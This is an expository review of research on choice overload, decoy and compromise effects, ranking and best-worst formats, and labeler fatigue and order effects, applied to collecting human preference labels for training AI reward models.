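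People who saw 40 charities were more satisfied with their decision than people who saw 5, but they also felt more regret and found the decision harder. This is evidence against Chernev and colleagues' conclusion that satisfaction and regret are interchangeable measures of overload. Results also differ between settings within charitable giving. Yeganloo and colleagues describe an Indonesian experiment in which people saw photographs and stories of individual recipients. They gave most when there were 3 recipients, less with 8 and least with 10. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. The odds that a person would try one were more than three times as high with 4 or 16 as with 1.

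### Why these results transfer poorly to labels

None of these outcomes measures whether people picked the option they would have judged best after careful thought. A shopper who buys no jam has not chosen a worse jam over a better one, and a donor can be satisfied with a careless choice. A paid labeler usually has to give an answer, so overload would more likely lead to hurried reading or guessing than to a refusal to choose. It could also make labelers choose "tie" or "skip" more often where those options are available.

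The set sizes also differ. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' collection, the small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34, while the labelers described earlier saw between 2 and 10 responses. Only a few experiments used set sizes near that range, and their results conflict. A comparison of 3 products with 10 showed overload of 0.48 standard deviations, while a comparison of 3 red wines with 12 showed a difference of 0.08 in the other direction. However, all the options in these experiments were quick to take in. Nine essays may take more effort to compare than 24 jams, and labeling often involves the difficulty, complexity and effort-saving that Chernev and colleagues associate with overload.

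Dean and colleagues give a reason to look for effects even in very small sets. They argue that the usual test for overload is too weak because it detects overload only when more people choose nothing from a larger set. In the jam study, 12 percent of shoppers bought jam when shown 6 jams, which implies that each jam had about a 2 percent chance of tempting a given shopper. If shoppers judged every jam independently, nearly 40 percent should have bought one when shown 24. If only 20 percent had done so, that would be a large overload effect, yet the usual test would count the rise from 12 to 20 percent as a benefit of more choice.

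In their own experiment, 1,832 people could keep a sure $3.50 or switch to an alternative whose value they had to work out from a sum written in words. Each person made ten choices, one with all 12 alternatives and nine with only one or two. On average, people kept the $3.50 more often in the small sets than in the large one, so the usual test would probably have found no overload. The stricter tests did find it, and they also showed that people kept the $3.50 more often with two alternatives than their choices with one alternative would predict. People can thus start avoiding effort when a third option is added, at least when each added option takes work to evaluate.

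### Set size and error in choices

Economists who study surveys have measured error more directly. In a discrete-choice survey, people choose repeatedly among options such as apartments or campsites, each described by a list of attributes. Economists usually analyze the answers with a formula like the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, but with an extra term for consistency:

P(choosing i) = e^(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(μVⱼ)

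Vᵢ is the value of option i to the person, the sum runs over all the options present, and μ is the scale, which falls as choices become more erratic. If two options differ in value by one point, people choose the better one 62 percent of the time when μ is 0.5, 73 percent when μ is 1 and 88 percent when μ is 2. The variance of the error is proportional to 1/μ², so halving μ quadruples the variance.

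Adding options can lower labelers' accuracy even if they are just as careful. Suppose one response is a point better than all the others, which are equally good, and μ stays at 1. People will choose the best response 73 percent of the time from a set of two, 48 percent from a set of four and 25 percent from a set of nine. Their accuracy falls because there are more inferior responses to choose from, even though the odds between any two responses have not changed. Evidence that a larger set makes labelers less careful has to come from a change in those odds or a fall in μ.

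DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, found that the error variance first fell and then rose as they added alternatives. Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, suggest that a few extra options may help because people are more likely to find one that clearly suits them, but that with more options the effort of comparing them outweighs this benefit. They describe the wider evidence as mixed.

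Weng and colleagues surveyed residents of New South Wales about restoring a wetland. Each question offered the present situation plus one, two or three alternatives, and each person saw only one format. The estimated preferences differed significantly between all three formats, but the estimates of how much people would pay for restoration did not. One possible reason is that a payment estimate divides one coefficient by another, so any change in μ cancels out. If larger sets only made labels noisier in this uniform way, a reward model would still rank responses correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

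The similarity of the options may matter as much as their number. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, combined the two in a single measure of complexity, entropy:

H = −Σ Qⱼ ln Qⱼ

Qⱼ is the share of people that a simple model predicts will choose option j. For a given number of options, entropy is highest when all are equally attractive. This maximum rises from 0.69 for two options to 2.20 for nine. Three options with predicted shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent have an entropy of 0.39, so by this measure that easy choice is less complex than a close choice between two options.

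Swait and Adamowicz expected error to peak at medium complexity, because simple choices take little effort and the most complex ones involve options so alike that there is little to get wrong. They analyzed ten datasets, four from real decisions and six from surveys, and found that error changed with complexity in eight. It peaked at medium complexity in four of these, including choices of apartments and of ways to commute in São Paulo. In the other four, including choices of yogurt and campsites, it fell steadily as complexity rose. People may have tried harder when the choice was close, though Swait and Adamowicz also consider it possible that error fell only because the options became more alike.

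These results don't show what happens when a designer adds a fifth or a ninth option, because each survey kept the number of options fixed. Within a survey, complexity varied with how close the options were. The analysis also assumed that everyone had the same tastes, so some of what it counted as error may have been real disagreement between people.

When a developer draws more responses from one model for labeling, the best two tend to be closer in quality. People notice when options are close. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, survey participants rated how hard each choice was, and the similarity of the options' overall value helped explain their ratings, as did the complexity of the attributes.

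Changing how people choose may help more than removing options. Besedeš and Deck (2015), in *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, tested ways of breaking a large set into a series of smaller choices. A tournament-style procedure reduced the effect of overload on decision quality. When people instead compared each new group with their favorite so far, the effect was not reduced, because they stuck with that favorite. Mantonakis and colleagues proposed the same habit to explain why their wine tasters preferred the first sample.

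### The similarity, compromise and attraction effects

A third option can add random error to the choice between two responses, and it can also shift preference toward one of them. Such a shift is called a context effect, and it violates IIA. Psychologists have studied three context effects in detail.

Suppose travelers split evenly between hotel A, which has a guest rating of 9 and costs $200, and hotel B, which has a rating of 6 and costs $120. The table shows invented but typical results of adding a third hotel, C.

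| Effect | Hotel C | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Absent | 50% | 50% | | 1 to 1 |
| Similarity | Rating 8.9, $198 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1 to 2 |
| Compromise | Rating 10, $320 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5 to 3 |
| Attraction | Rating 8, $220 | 58% | 40% | 2% | About 3 to 2 |

The similarity effect is the near-copy problem that Debreu raised, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. Amos Tversky explained this in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972) by proposing that people narrow down their options one feature at a time. Travelers who care most about quality keep both A and its near-copy, then split between them, while travelers who care most about price still choose B.

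In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when a new option makes it the middle of the range. Hotel A was the expensive choice until the addition of the pricier Hotel C made it the middle one. Itamar Simonson, in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), argued that people who are unsure of their preferences look for a choice they can justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify.

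In the attraction effect, the new option is a decoy that is worse than A in every respect but not worse than B in every respect. For example, hotel C has a lower rating and a higher price than A, but a better rating than B. Almost nobody chooses C, but more people choose A when C is included. One explanation is that A is clearly better than C, which gives people a reason to pick it.

The attraction effect is a more serious problem for choice models than the similarity effect. Many models that drop IIA still assume regularity, which means that adding an option can never increase another option's share. The similarity effect is compatible with regularity because A only loses share. In the attraction effect, A's share rises from 50 to 58 percent, so no model that assumes regularity can fit the data. Choice overload also violates regularity when a larger display leads more people to buy nothing.

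### Do decoys work outside tables of numbers?

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). Students chose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, each described by two attributes. When the researchers added a decoy, a larger share of students, on average, chose the option that dominated it. Many later experiments replicated the result, usually with options laid out in the same way.

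In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin questioned how widely the attraction effect applies. They could produce it when numbers described every attribute, but generally not when people experienced the product, for example by tasting a drink, or when a photograph conveyed the quality of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that they had also rarely obtained the effect with pictures and verbal descriptions. In *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2021), Jennifer Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett found no effect in choices among films.

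Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that the effect depends on conditions that many of the failed experiments did not meet. People must notice that one option dominates the decoy, and they must not already have a strong preference between the other two options. Simonson similarly argued that an experiment does not test the theory if people don't recognize the dominance. Huber, Payne and Puto's defense of the theory is reasonable, but they also concede much of the practical point, since people outside the laboratory often can't see at a glance that one option is worse in every respect.

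However, context effects can also occur without numbers. In *Not Just for Consumers* (2013), Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found all three effects when people judged which of several rectangles had the largest area, with height and width as the two attributes. In *When the Good Looks Bad* (2018), Mikhail Spektor and colleagues found the reverse of the attraction effect with similar shapes, so even the direction of a decoy's influence can depend on how the options look.

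### What this implies for AI responses

Labelers read a chatbot's responses as prose, without a table rating each one's accuracy, clarity and tone. Two responses usually differ in many small ways, which makes it hard to see when one is worse in every respect. On this evidence, a typical third response is unlikely to work as a decoy, so a strong attraction effect in tables of numbers is a poor basis for estimating how much context distorts preference labels.

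Some labeling tasks come closer to the laboratory conditions because it is easy to see that one option dominates another. Two responses from one model may be nearly identical except that one contains an obvious arithmetic mistake, or two images may have the same composition except that one shows a hand with six fingers. The interface can also give labelers numbers to compare. InstructGPT's labelers rated each response before ranking the set, so they had something like a table of attributes.

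The compromise effect requires only that options vary along a range people can see, and labelers notice the length of a response before reading it. A 300-word answer is the longer option when paired with a 100-word answer, but it becomes the middle option when a 900-word answer is added. If labelers choose it more often in the second case, a reward model could learn a preference for medium length that depends on which other responses the developer happened to include. This prediction comes from the consumer experiments, and it would fail if labelers have firm views about how long an answer should be.

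The similarity effect is the most likely of the three effects when labelers pick only the best of several responses from one model. A full ranking reduces this vote-splitting because a labeler who likes two versions of an answer can rank both above the alternative.

Statistical models that relax IIA can represent some of these effects, but only if the data include which responses appeared together. A developer can test the same pair in different choice sets, with labelers and positions assigned at random, and infer the likely cause of any change from its direction. If the odds of A over B move toward even whichever third response appears, the larger set is probably adding error. If they move toward A with one third response and toward B with another, labelers are responding to the context.

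## Studies of ranking several items at once

A labeler who ranks a whole set of responses has to place every one, while a labeler who picks only the best can ignore the order of the rest. Ranking K responses gives the developer K(K − 1)/2 pairs for relatively little reading. Judging nine responses one pair at a time would take 36 comparisons and 72 readings, but a labeler who ranks them together can read each one once.

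Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but a labeler doesn't judge each pair separately. A labeler who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C, perhaps without comparing those two directly. A perfectly efficient sorter needs at most 19 comparisons to order nine responses, so at least 17 of the 36 pairs follow from other judgments. A labeler who compares only neighbors in the final order needs just 8, and the other 28 pairs follow from those. One mistake can therefore affect several pairs. If a labeler misses a false claim in the worst of nine responses and ranks it first, 8 of the 36 pairs are wrong, whereas the same mistake in a single paired comparison would make only one label wrong.

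Designers can also ask for less than a full ranking. The table shows how many pairs each kind of task settles.

| Responses shown | Pick the best | Pick the best and worst | Rank them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 9 | 8 | 15 | 36 |

### Do people settle the extremes first?

Researchers who favor asking for the best and worst often argue that people can identify the two ends of a ranking more easily than the middle. *Testing the stability of utility parameters in repeated best, repeated best-worst* (Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues, 2017) provides relevant data from 822 students at the University of Warsaw, who ranked sets of four holidays that differed in price, length, accommodation and other features. In some sessions, students picked the best holiday, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In others, they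 picked the best, then the worst, then the better of the middle two. In a third kind of session, they could mark either a best or a worst option at each step.

When students could choose, they worked from the top down in 73 percent of tasks and alternated between best and worst in only 11 percent. Only 128 students used the same pattern every time, all of them working from the top down. Someone who clicks on the best option first may already have noticed the worst, so the clicks don't fully show the order in which people think. Still, they give little support to the idea that people naturally pick the best and worst first and then fill in the middle.

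The order in which students had to pick items made little difference to the rankings. Giergiczny and colleagues report that the top-down and alternating formats gave the same first choice in 93.8 percent of cases and the same full order in 86.4 percent. Different students ranked a given set in each format, so these figures compare groups rather than one person's two attempts.

### Error at lower ranks

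Since the early 1980s, marketing researchers and economists have tested whether people rank their lower choices as consistently as their top ones. They usually use the Plackett-Luce model, which they call the rank-ordered or exploded logit because it breaks a ranking into a series of choices. If the model is correct, these choices all reflect the same preferences, so adding the lower ranks should give the same estimates as first choices alone, but more precisely.

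Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin found in 1982 that the assumption that the same preferences apply at every rank often fails. They used a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the data fit a model with the same preferences at every rank and a model with separate preferences for each rank. If the second model fits much better, preferences differ between ranks. Chapman and Staelin advised analysts to add ranks from the top and stop when the test shows such a difference.

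Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud studied rankings of eight mobile phone options in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (1987). They compared estimates from the top ranks with estimates from deeper rankings, which should agree if the model is correct. But the estimated effects of the phones' features shrank toward zero as they included lower ranks, which would happen if people chose more erratically further down. Hausman and Ruud proposed giving each rank its own value of μ, the consistency term described earlier. In 1992, Moshe Ben-Akiva, Takayuki Morikawa and Fumiaki Shiroishi also found that preferences differed between ranks. They allowed for the possibility that people both become less consistent and change how they decide as they move down the list.

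Giergiczny and colleagues measured the size of this effect. The table gives μ for the second and third picks, relative to a value of 1 for the first. Because the researchers had full rankings from both formats, they could also analyze each set as if students had used the other format.

| How students picked | How the model treated the picks | μ, second pick | μ, third pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top down | Top down | 0.83 | 0.87 |
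| Top down | Alternating | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | Top down | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Alternating | Alternating | 1.02 | 0.56 |

In the top-down format, the error variance was about 45 percent higher for the second pick than for the first. With that increase, the chance of choosing an option over one that is a point worse falls from 73 to 70 percent. In the alternating format, people seem to pick the worst option as consistently as the best, but the error variance is more than three times as high for the final choice between the middle two.

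These figures depend almost entirely on how the researchers modelled the picks, rather than on what the students did. The same rankings look moderately noisy at both lower steps under one model, but very noisy at only the last step under the other. One reason is that the Plackett-Luce formula gives different probabilities when it ranks items from worst to best. In the earlier example, where three items have exponentiated scores of 4, 2 and 1, the usual formula puts the weakest item last 61 percent of the time. A version that picks the worst item first, reversing the signs of the scores before exponentiating them, puts it last 57 percent of the time.

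### Can consistent people look inconsistent?

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, take this objection further. They simulated people who always know their preferences and rank without mistakes. Each option's value to a person has one part the analyst can predict and another that varies from person to person. Plackett-Luce is exactly right only if the varying part follows the extreme value distribution, which is lopsided. Yan and Yoo tried several other distributions, including the normal distribution.

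One of their worked examples uses a uniform distribution and three options. The probabilities they give for each ranking imply that 87.5 percent of people prefer option 1 to option 3. Among people who rank option 2 first, only 80 percent do, because these people tend to like option 1 less than most people do. Plackett-Luce assumes that the two percentages are equal, which is the IIA assumption again. An analyst who relies on it will conclude that people choose less carefully after their first choice is removed, even though everyone in the example ranks the options without error.

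The false signal can be large. In a simulation with five options, 500 people and normally distributed values, the average estimate of μ fell to 0.82 for the second pick, 0.71 for the third and 0.63 for the fourth. The likelihood ratio test on the full rankings indicated a disagreement between ranks in 94.5 percent of samples, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected from a valid test of careless ranking. The drop to 0.83 among the Warsaw students is therefore weak evidence that they took less care with their second choice.

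Yan and Yoo show that falling consistency can be an illusion, but it may also be real. *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (2012) points out that some people cannot rank every option, and that using their complete rankings anyway may bias the results substantially. People may also have good reasons to judge the top and bottom differently. *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice* (2023) notes that families may use different criteria for their top schools than for those further down, either because their preferences really change or because they are tired of deciding. Similarly, a labeler might choose the best of four chatbot answers for its insight but order the bottom two by which contains the more dangerous mistake.

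### How many rankings are random?

A more direct way to detect careless ranking is to ask people a question with a known answer. Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, did this in a YouGov survey of 1,082 American adults. In the main question, respondents ranked four sources of their identity by importance: political party, race, gender and religion. In a second, which Atsusaka and Kim call an anchor question, they ranked four communities from smallest to largest: household, neighborhood, city or town, and state. The software shuffled the items in both questions for each person.

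Of the 1,082 people, 754 gave the right order, or 69.7 percent. Some of them must have been lucky, because four items have 24 possible orders and a random answer is right one time in 24. If p is the share of people who answer at random and everyone else answers correctly, then

share correct = (1 − p) + p/24

Solving this for a correct share of 69.7 percent gives p = 31.6 percent. Atsusaka and Kim assume that the same share answered the identity question at random, so they recommend making the two questions similar and placing them side by side.

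This estimate may be too high because it counts every wrong answer as random, including those from people who misread the instruction and ranked the communities from largest to smallest. Atsusaka and Kim acknowledge that analysts may sometimes want to accept more than one answer, and advise erring toward a low estimate.

The shuffled order provides a second check that does not need an anchor question. If everyone answers thoughtfully, the order in which the items appear should be unrelated to how people rank them, and each of the 24 possible patterns down the screen should appear 4.2 percent of the time. On the identity question, 8.8 percent of people ranked the items exactly as they appeared and 6.7 percent ranked them in reverse order. Among people who got the anchor question right, the patterns on that question were close to even. Among those who got it wrong, about 20 percent had ranked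 the items straight down or straight up the screen, compared with the 8 percent expected by chance.

Rankings of the identities that ran straight down or straight up the screen together exceeded their expected share by only about 7 percentage points. If nearly a third of people answered at random, most of them left a less obvious pattern. A developer who checks only for straight-down rankings could miss most careless ones.

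Shuffling stops random answers from favoring any particular item, but those answers still make preferences look weaker than they are. If thoughtful people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, random answers at this rate lower the recorded preference to 71 percent. In Atsusaka and Kim's survey, the raw data made party look about as important to people as race, but the corrected data showed that people rarely ranked party first. The corrected gap between the average ranks of party and gender was 1.4 to 1.55 times as large as the uncorrected gap, depending on the correction method.

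Random answers also didn't come from one fixed group of careless people. Passing one attention check was only weakly correlated with passing another (0.25), so removing everyone who fails a single check would discard some good rankings and keep some random ones. Yet Atsusaka and Kim found that only 3 of 28 studies using ranking questions in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2023 mentioned possible measurement error.

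The share could be lower than a third among AI labelers, because companies can train them, check their work and dismiss them, which a polling firm can hardly do with its respondents. But it could also be higher, because labelers have to read several hundred words per item, while Atsusaka and Kim's respondents read only a word or two.

### Ranking formats

What a low-effort answer looks like depends on the format of the question, and Atsusaka and Kim describe possible examples for several common designs. In a drag-and-drop list, a careless person might leave the items where they are. In a grid with one row per item and one column per rank, they might click along the diagonal. With boxes for numbers, they might type 1, 2, 3, 4 down the page. Each of these answers records the order on the screen as the person's preference.

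Drag-and-drop makes it easiest to submit a ranking without comparing the items, because the list starts as a complete ranking. Number boxes and grids require an entry for each item. If the software always lists one company's model first, labelers who submit a drag-and-drop list untouched will all be recorded as preferring that model.

Formats also differ in whether they allow ties. A labeler who cannot tell two responses apart but has to order them will effectively choose at random, and the published pair will look like any other. A tie gives a reward model no winner to learn from, but it prevents the model from learning a preference the labeler didn't have. *Ranking* (Timbrook and Moroney, 2016) studied a format in which people drag options into a row of bins and can put two options in the same bin to rank them equally. People can also leave gaps between options, so the paper examined whether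 readers treat the distance between two options as meaningful.

### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, labelers pick only the best and worst responses in a set, which spares them most of the work of ordering the rest. If a labeler picks A as best and D as worst from responses A, B, C and D, only the order of B and C remains unknown, so two picks settle five of the six pairs. The advantage shrinks in larger sets. With nine responses, two picks settle 15 of 36 pairs.

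Language researchers often use the method to place thousands of items on one scale. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, used it to measure how close 5,500 pairs of sentences are in meaning. They made 11,000 sets of four pairs, with each pair in about eight sets, and collected 21,936 judgments from 389 crowdworkers. Comparing every pair with every other pair would have taken about 15 million judgments.

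They scored each item by simple counting:

score = share of times picked as best − share of times picked as worst

If an item appears in 16 judgments and workers pick it as best 9 times and as worst once, it scores 9/16 − 1/16 = 0.5. To check reliability, Abdalla and colleagues split the judgments on each set into two halves, scored the items separately from each half and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Over 1,000 random splits, the correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

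That figure depends on more than the two-pick format. Abdalla and colleagues mixed in questions with known answers, immediately corrected workers who got them wrong, and discarded all the work of those who scored below about 70 percent. They also compared each item with different items across sets. A developer usually compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so four responses may appear together in one set and never again. If one labeler judges that set, the counting formula gives the response picked as best a score of 1, the one picked as worst −1, and the other two 0.

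Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared the method with rating scales in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), using judgments of how positive or negative words and short phrases are. Best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores from the same total number of judgments. This is good evidence that relative judgments can be worth the effort, but people can't take in four chatbot answers at a glance as they can four short phrases. Reliability also means only that repeated measurements agree. If workers share a habit of choosing the top item and the layout never changes, two halves of the data will contain the same bias and may agree very well.

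Best-worst tasks are vulnerable to order effects. In *Position Bias in Best-worst Scaling Surveys* (2015), Danny Campbell and Seda Erdem studied a survey in which people chose the institutions they trusted most and least for information about nanotechnology in food. They concluded that many people used an institution's position in the list as a cue, and that this bias was stronger in choices of the most trusted institution than of the least trusted. Krosnick and Alwin found a similar asymmetry between choices of the most and least desirable qualities of a child. When someone picks the best and worst of four responses, the two picks reveal the order of five pairs. The best pick alone determines three of them, so a bias confined to that pick can still distort most of the data.

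### Are the extra pairs worth having?

In Yan and Yoo's five-option simulation, full rankings from 100 people gave estimates about as precise as first choices from 300 when the model's assumptions were correct. When values followed a normal distribution, full rankings were still more precise but gave smaller estimates. One coefficient with a true value of 1 averaged 1.12 from first choices and 0.91 from full rankings. The other two coefficients shrank by almost the same proportion, so the relative importance of each feature barely changed. A reward model affected only in this way would still put responses in the right order.

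Developers who split each ranking into pairs avoid much of this distortion. Yan and Yoo's simulated people order any two options the same way whatever else is in the set, so their rankings contain the same pairs that separate comparisons would produce. But splitting does not help with careless people. One random ranking of nine responses adds 36 random pairs to the training data, while one random paired comparison adds only one.

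A change in preferences further down the ranking would be more harmful than noise, because it could train the reward model on the wrong priorities. Giergiczny and colleagues found signs of such a change. Their models fit the data better when preferences, and not just consistency, could differ between picks. Estimates of how much people would pay for a feature also differed, which a change in μ alone would not cause. They found similar instability in two British surveys in which commuters marked the best and worst of three travel options. The holiday study had about 38,000 rankings in each format, so statistical tests can detect differences too small to matter, and a wrong error distribution could explain some of them. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that what makes an answer worst is simply the opposite of what makes it best.

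The lower ranks still seem worth collecting for small sets. When options are close, the information in a choice is roughly proportional to μ², so the Warsaw students' second and third picks carried about 69 and 76 percent as much information per comparison as their first. Those picks required no new reading because the students had already seen all four holidays. The case for ranking nine long responses is weaker, because a labeler who has forgotten the third response by the time they reach the eighth must reread it or guess.

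## Studies of fatigue and drift over long sessions

A labeler's hundredth judgment may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the responses. With practice, people learn the instructions and work out what they value, which can make their answers more consistent. Tiredness or boredom can make their answers more erratic, or lead them to take shortcuts such as always picking the response on the left. The item they have just judged can also influence their next judgment, even when they are practiced and alert.

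Learning and fatigue can mask each other. If people learn and tire at about the same rate, their late answers will be as consistent as their early ones, and a researcher who compares the two will find no change. The researcher would also miss the influence of the previous item, which can be seen only by comparing each answer with the one before it.

### Repeated choices in surveys

Economists test for fatigue by checking whether μ, the consistency term introduced earlier, falls during a survey. Much of the concern about long surveys goes back to Bradley and Daly's *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (1994), which analyzed a survey where people made up to 16 choices between two options, 13 on average, and found that μ fell significantly as the survey went on. Savage and Waldman's *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (2008) found that, over a series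 of choices about high-speed internet service, the quality of answers fell among people who responded online, while those who responded by mail stayed consistent.

Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) revisited the question in *Not bored yet*, using five travel surveys with 8 to 16 choices per person. Each person saw the choices in a random order, so hard questions were no more likely to come late than early. The table shows μ at the last choice in four of the surveys, with μ set to 1 at the first choice.

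| Survey | People | Choices each | μ at the last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll lanes, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll lanes, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll lanes, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | Up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Other Danish travelers | 1,725 | Up to 8 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 |
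| Other Sydney travelers | 205 | 16 | 1.09 |

Of these values, only the two higher ones from Atlanta and the low one from Denmark differ significantly from 1. When the value rises from 1 to 1.23, the chance of choosing an option over one that is a point worse rises from 73 to 77 percent. In the fifth survey, 304 Australian commuters made 16 choices each and showed some signs of learning but none of fatigue.

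In their first choice, the Danish travelers picked the left-hand option so often that travel time had no significant effect. This made their first choices easy to predict, so μ was high. At the second choice they favored the left less and μ dropped to 0.35, so the drop probably doesn't mean that they became careless. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may simplify an unfamiliar first task by taking the first option. An order effect can therefore be strongest before people have had time to tire, and a high μ does not guarantee that they are weighing the options.

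Practice may also change what people care about. In the rail survey, people's sensitivity to time, cost and safety increased by different amounts as they went on. They may have been discovering their preferences, in which case early and late answers record somewhat different preferences even if people take the same care throughout. Changes in μ mattered less. When Hess and colleagues allowed for them, their estimates of how much people would pay for faster travel barely changed in any of the surveys.

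Political scientists tested a longer series of choices in 2015. They paid 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, $1.25 each to choose one candidate from each of 30 pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. A table described each pair by 4 to 20 attributes, always including party and education. A candidate's party changed the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. Education changed it by 19, 15 and 14 points. Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, too early for fatigue to be a likely cause. A survey of 1,613 people from a different online panel gave similar results.

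*Learning and Fatigue in Real Discrete Choice Experiments* (Jiang, Penn and Hu, 2025) found no significant learning or fatigue in three sets of repeated two-option choices. Whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no significant difference.

### Why the survey results differ

Bradley and Daly's result may come from an unusual design. The survey software drew nine options for each person and showed random pairs of them until it could infer the person's full ranking. Hess and colleagues think that seeing the same options repeatedly may have tired or bored people. The result could also have arisen without fatigue or boredom if the software skipped pairs whose order it could already infer. That would have left many of the closest pairs until late, and close choices are harder to predict even when people are careful. A developer who asks one labeler to compare nine responses to the same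 prompt, two at a time, would largely recreate this design.

The gap between mail and online answers is harder to explain, because the Atlanta and rail surveys also ran online and μ showed no sustained decline in either. People can put a paper questionnaire aside and come back to it later, which might protect them from fatigue.

Some studies found both learning and fatigue. In two surveys reviewed by Hess and colleagues, consistency improved over the first six and first nine choices, respectively, and then fell. Consistency also rose and then fell in an experiment with 96 choices. Yet in a survey with 16 choices, the last one was the most reliable. These results don't show that fatigue begins after a particular number of choices. A designer who stops early to avoid fatigue may collect a larger share of answers from people who are still learning.

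### The influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether people's labels depend on the label they gave just before. Their basic model is

label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label + error

The expert label stands for the correct answer. If people judge each item independently, β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ means the new label tends to resemble the previous one, and a negative β₁ means people tend to switch. For tasks with two possible answers, Mathur and colleagues used a logistic version of the model, in which β₁ changes the odds of an answer.

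In one of these tasks, workers read about two events and said which happened first. After Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who gave the same answer to every item, β₁ was −0.51, meaning the odds of giving an answer were 40 percent lower after the same answer than after its opposite. A worker with a 50 percent chance of giving an answer after its opposite would have a 37 percent chance of repeating it. In another task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and β₁ was −0.19, which lowers the odds by 17 percent.

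A possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, in which people who expect a roughly even mix of answers feel that a long run of one answer must be a mistake. Labelers who compare pairs of responses might feel this after picking the left one five times in a row, even if it was better each time. Contrast is another possible reason, because a strong item can make the next one look weak.

When people rate items on a scale, the bias can run in the opposite direction, with each score pulled toward the last. In a third task, workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well translations preserved the meaning of a text. Among good workers, a score one standard deviation higher was followed by a score 0.03 standard deviations higher (β₁ = 0.03). The effect was about six times as large among workers whose ratings had failed quality checks. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the last score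 and don't adjust far enough from it.

Each worker rated 100 translations in a sitting. Rejected workers did not improve with practice, but among good workers β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of the sitting to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last, probably because they were settling on how to use the scale.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias if everyone sees the items in the same order. When Mathur and colleagues used one rating per translation, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. When they averaged 15 ratings per translation, the gap was still 0.12. Part of this gap may exist because better translations happened to follow high-scoring ones, since the comparison did not adjust for translation quality and a β₁ of 0.03 would produce a gap of less than 0.1.

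If each worker sees a different random order, the influence of the previous item becomes random error that averages out. If workers share an order, averages for whole translation systems are still fairly reliable as long as the order is random and the sample is large, but scores for individual translations are not. Mathur and colleagues warn against using those individual scores to train automatic metrics, which is similar to training a reward model. Jacob Beck and colleagues also found, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), that annotators' judgments changed with the order of the items.

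### Drift over weeks of annotation

Large annotation projects can last for weeks, and people's standards may shift between sittings as well as within them. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement, corrected for guessing, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. More than half of that fall came between the fourth and fifth batches.

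The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot. The change is modest, however, because careful labeling of randomly ordered tweets with the final dataset's mix of labels would produce runs of about 1.6. A batch with more neutral tweets than usual would produce longer runs.

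The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Neither tweet length nor labeling speed explained the decline in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of the speed-up came early, while agreement was still high.

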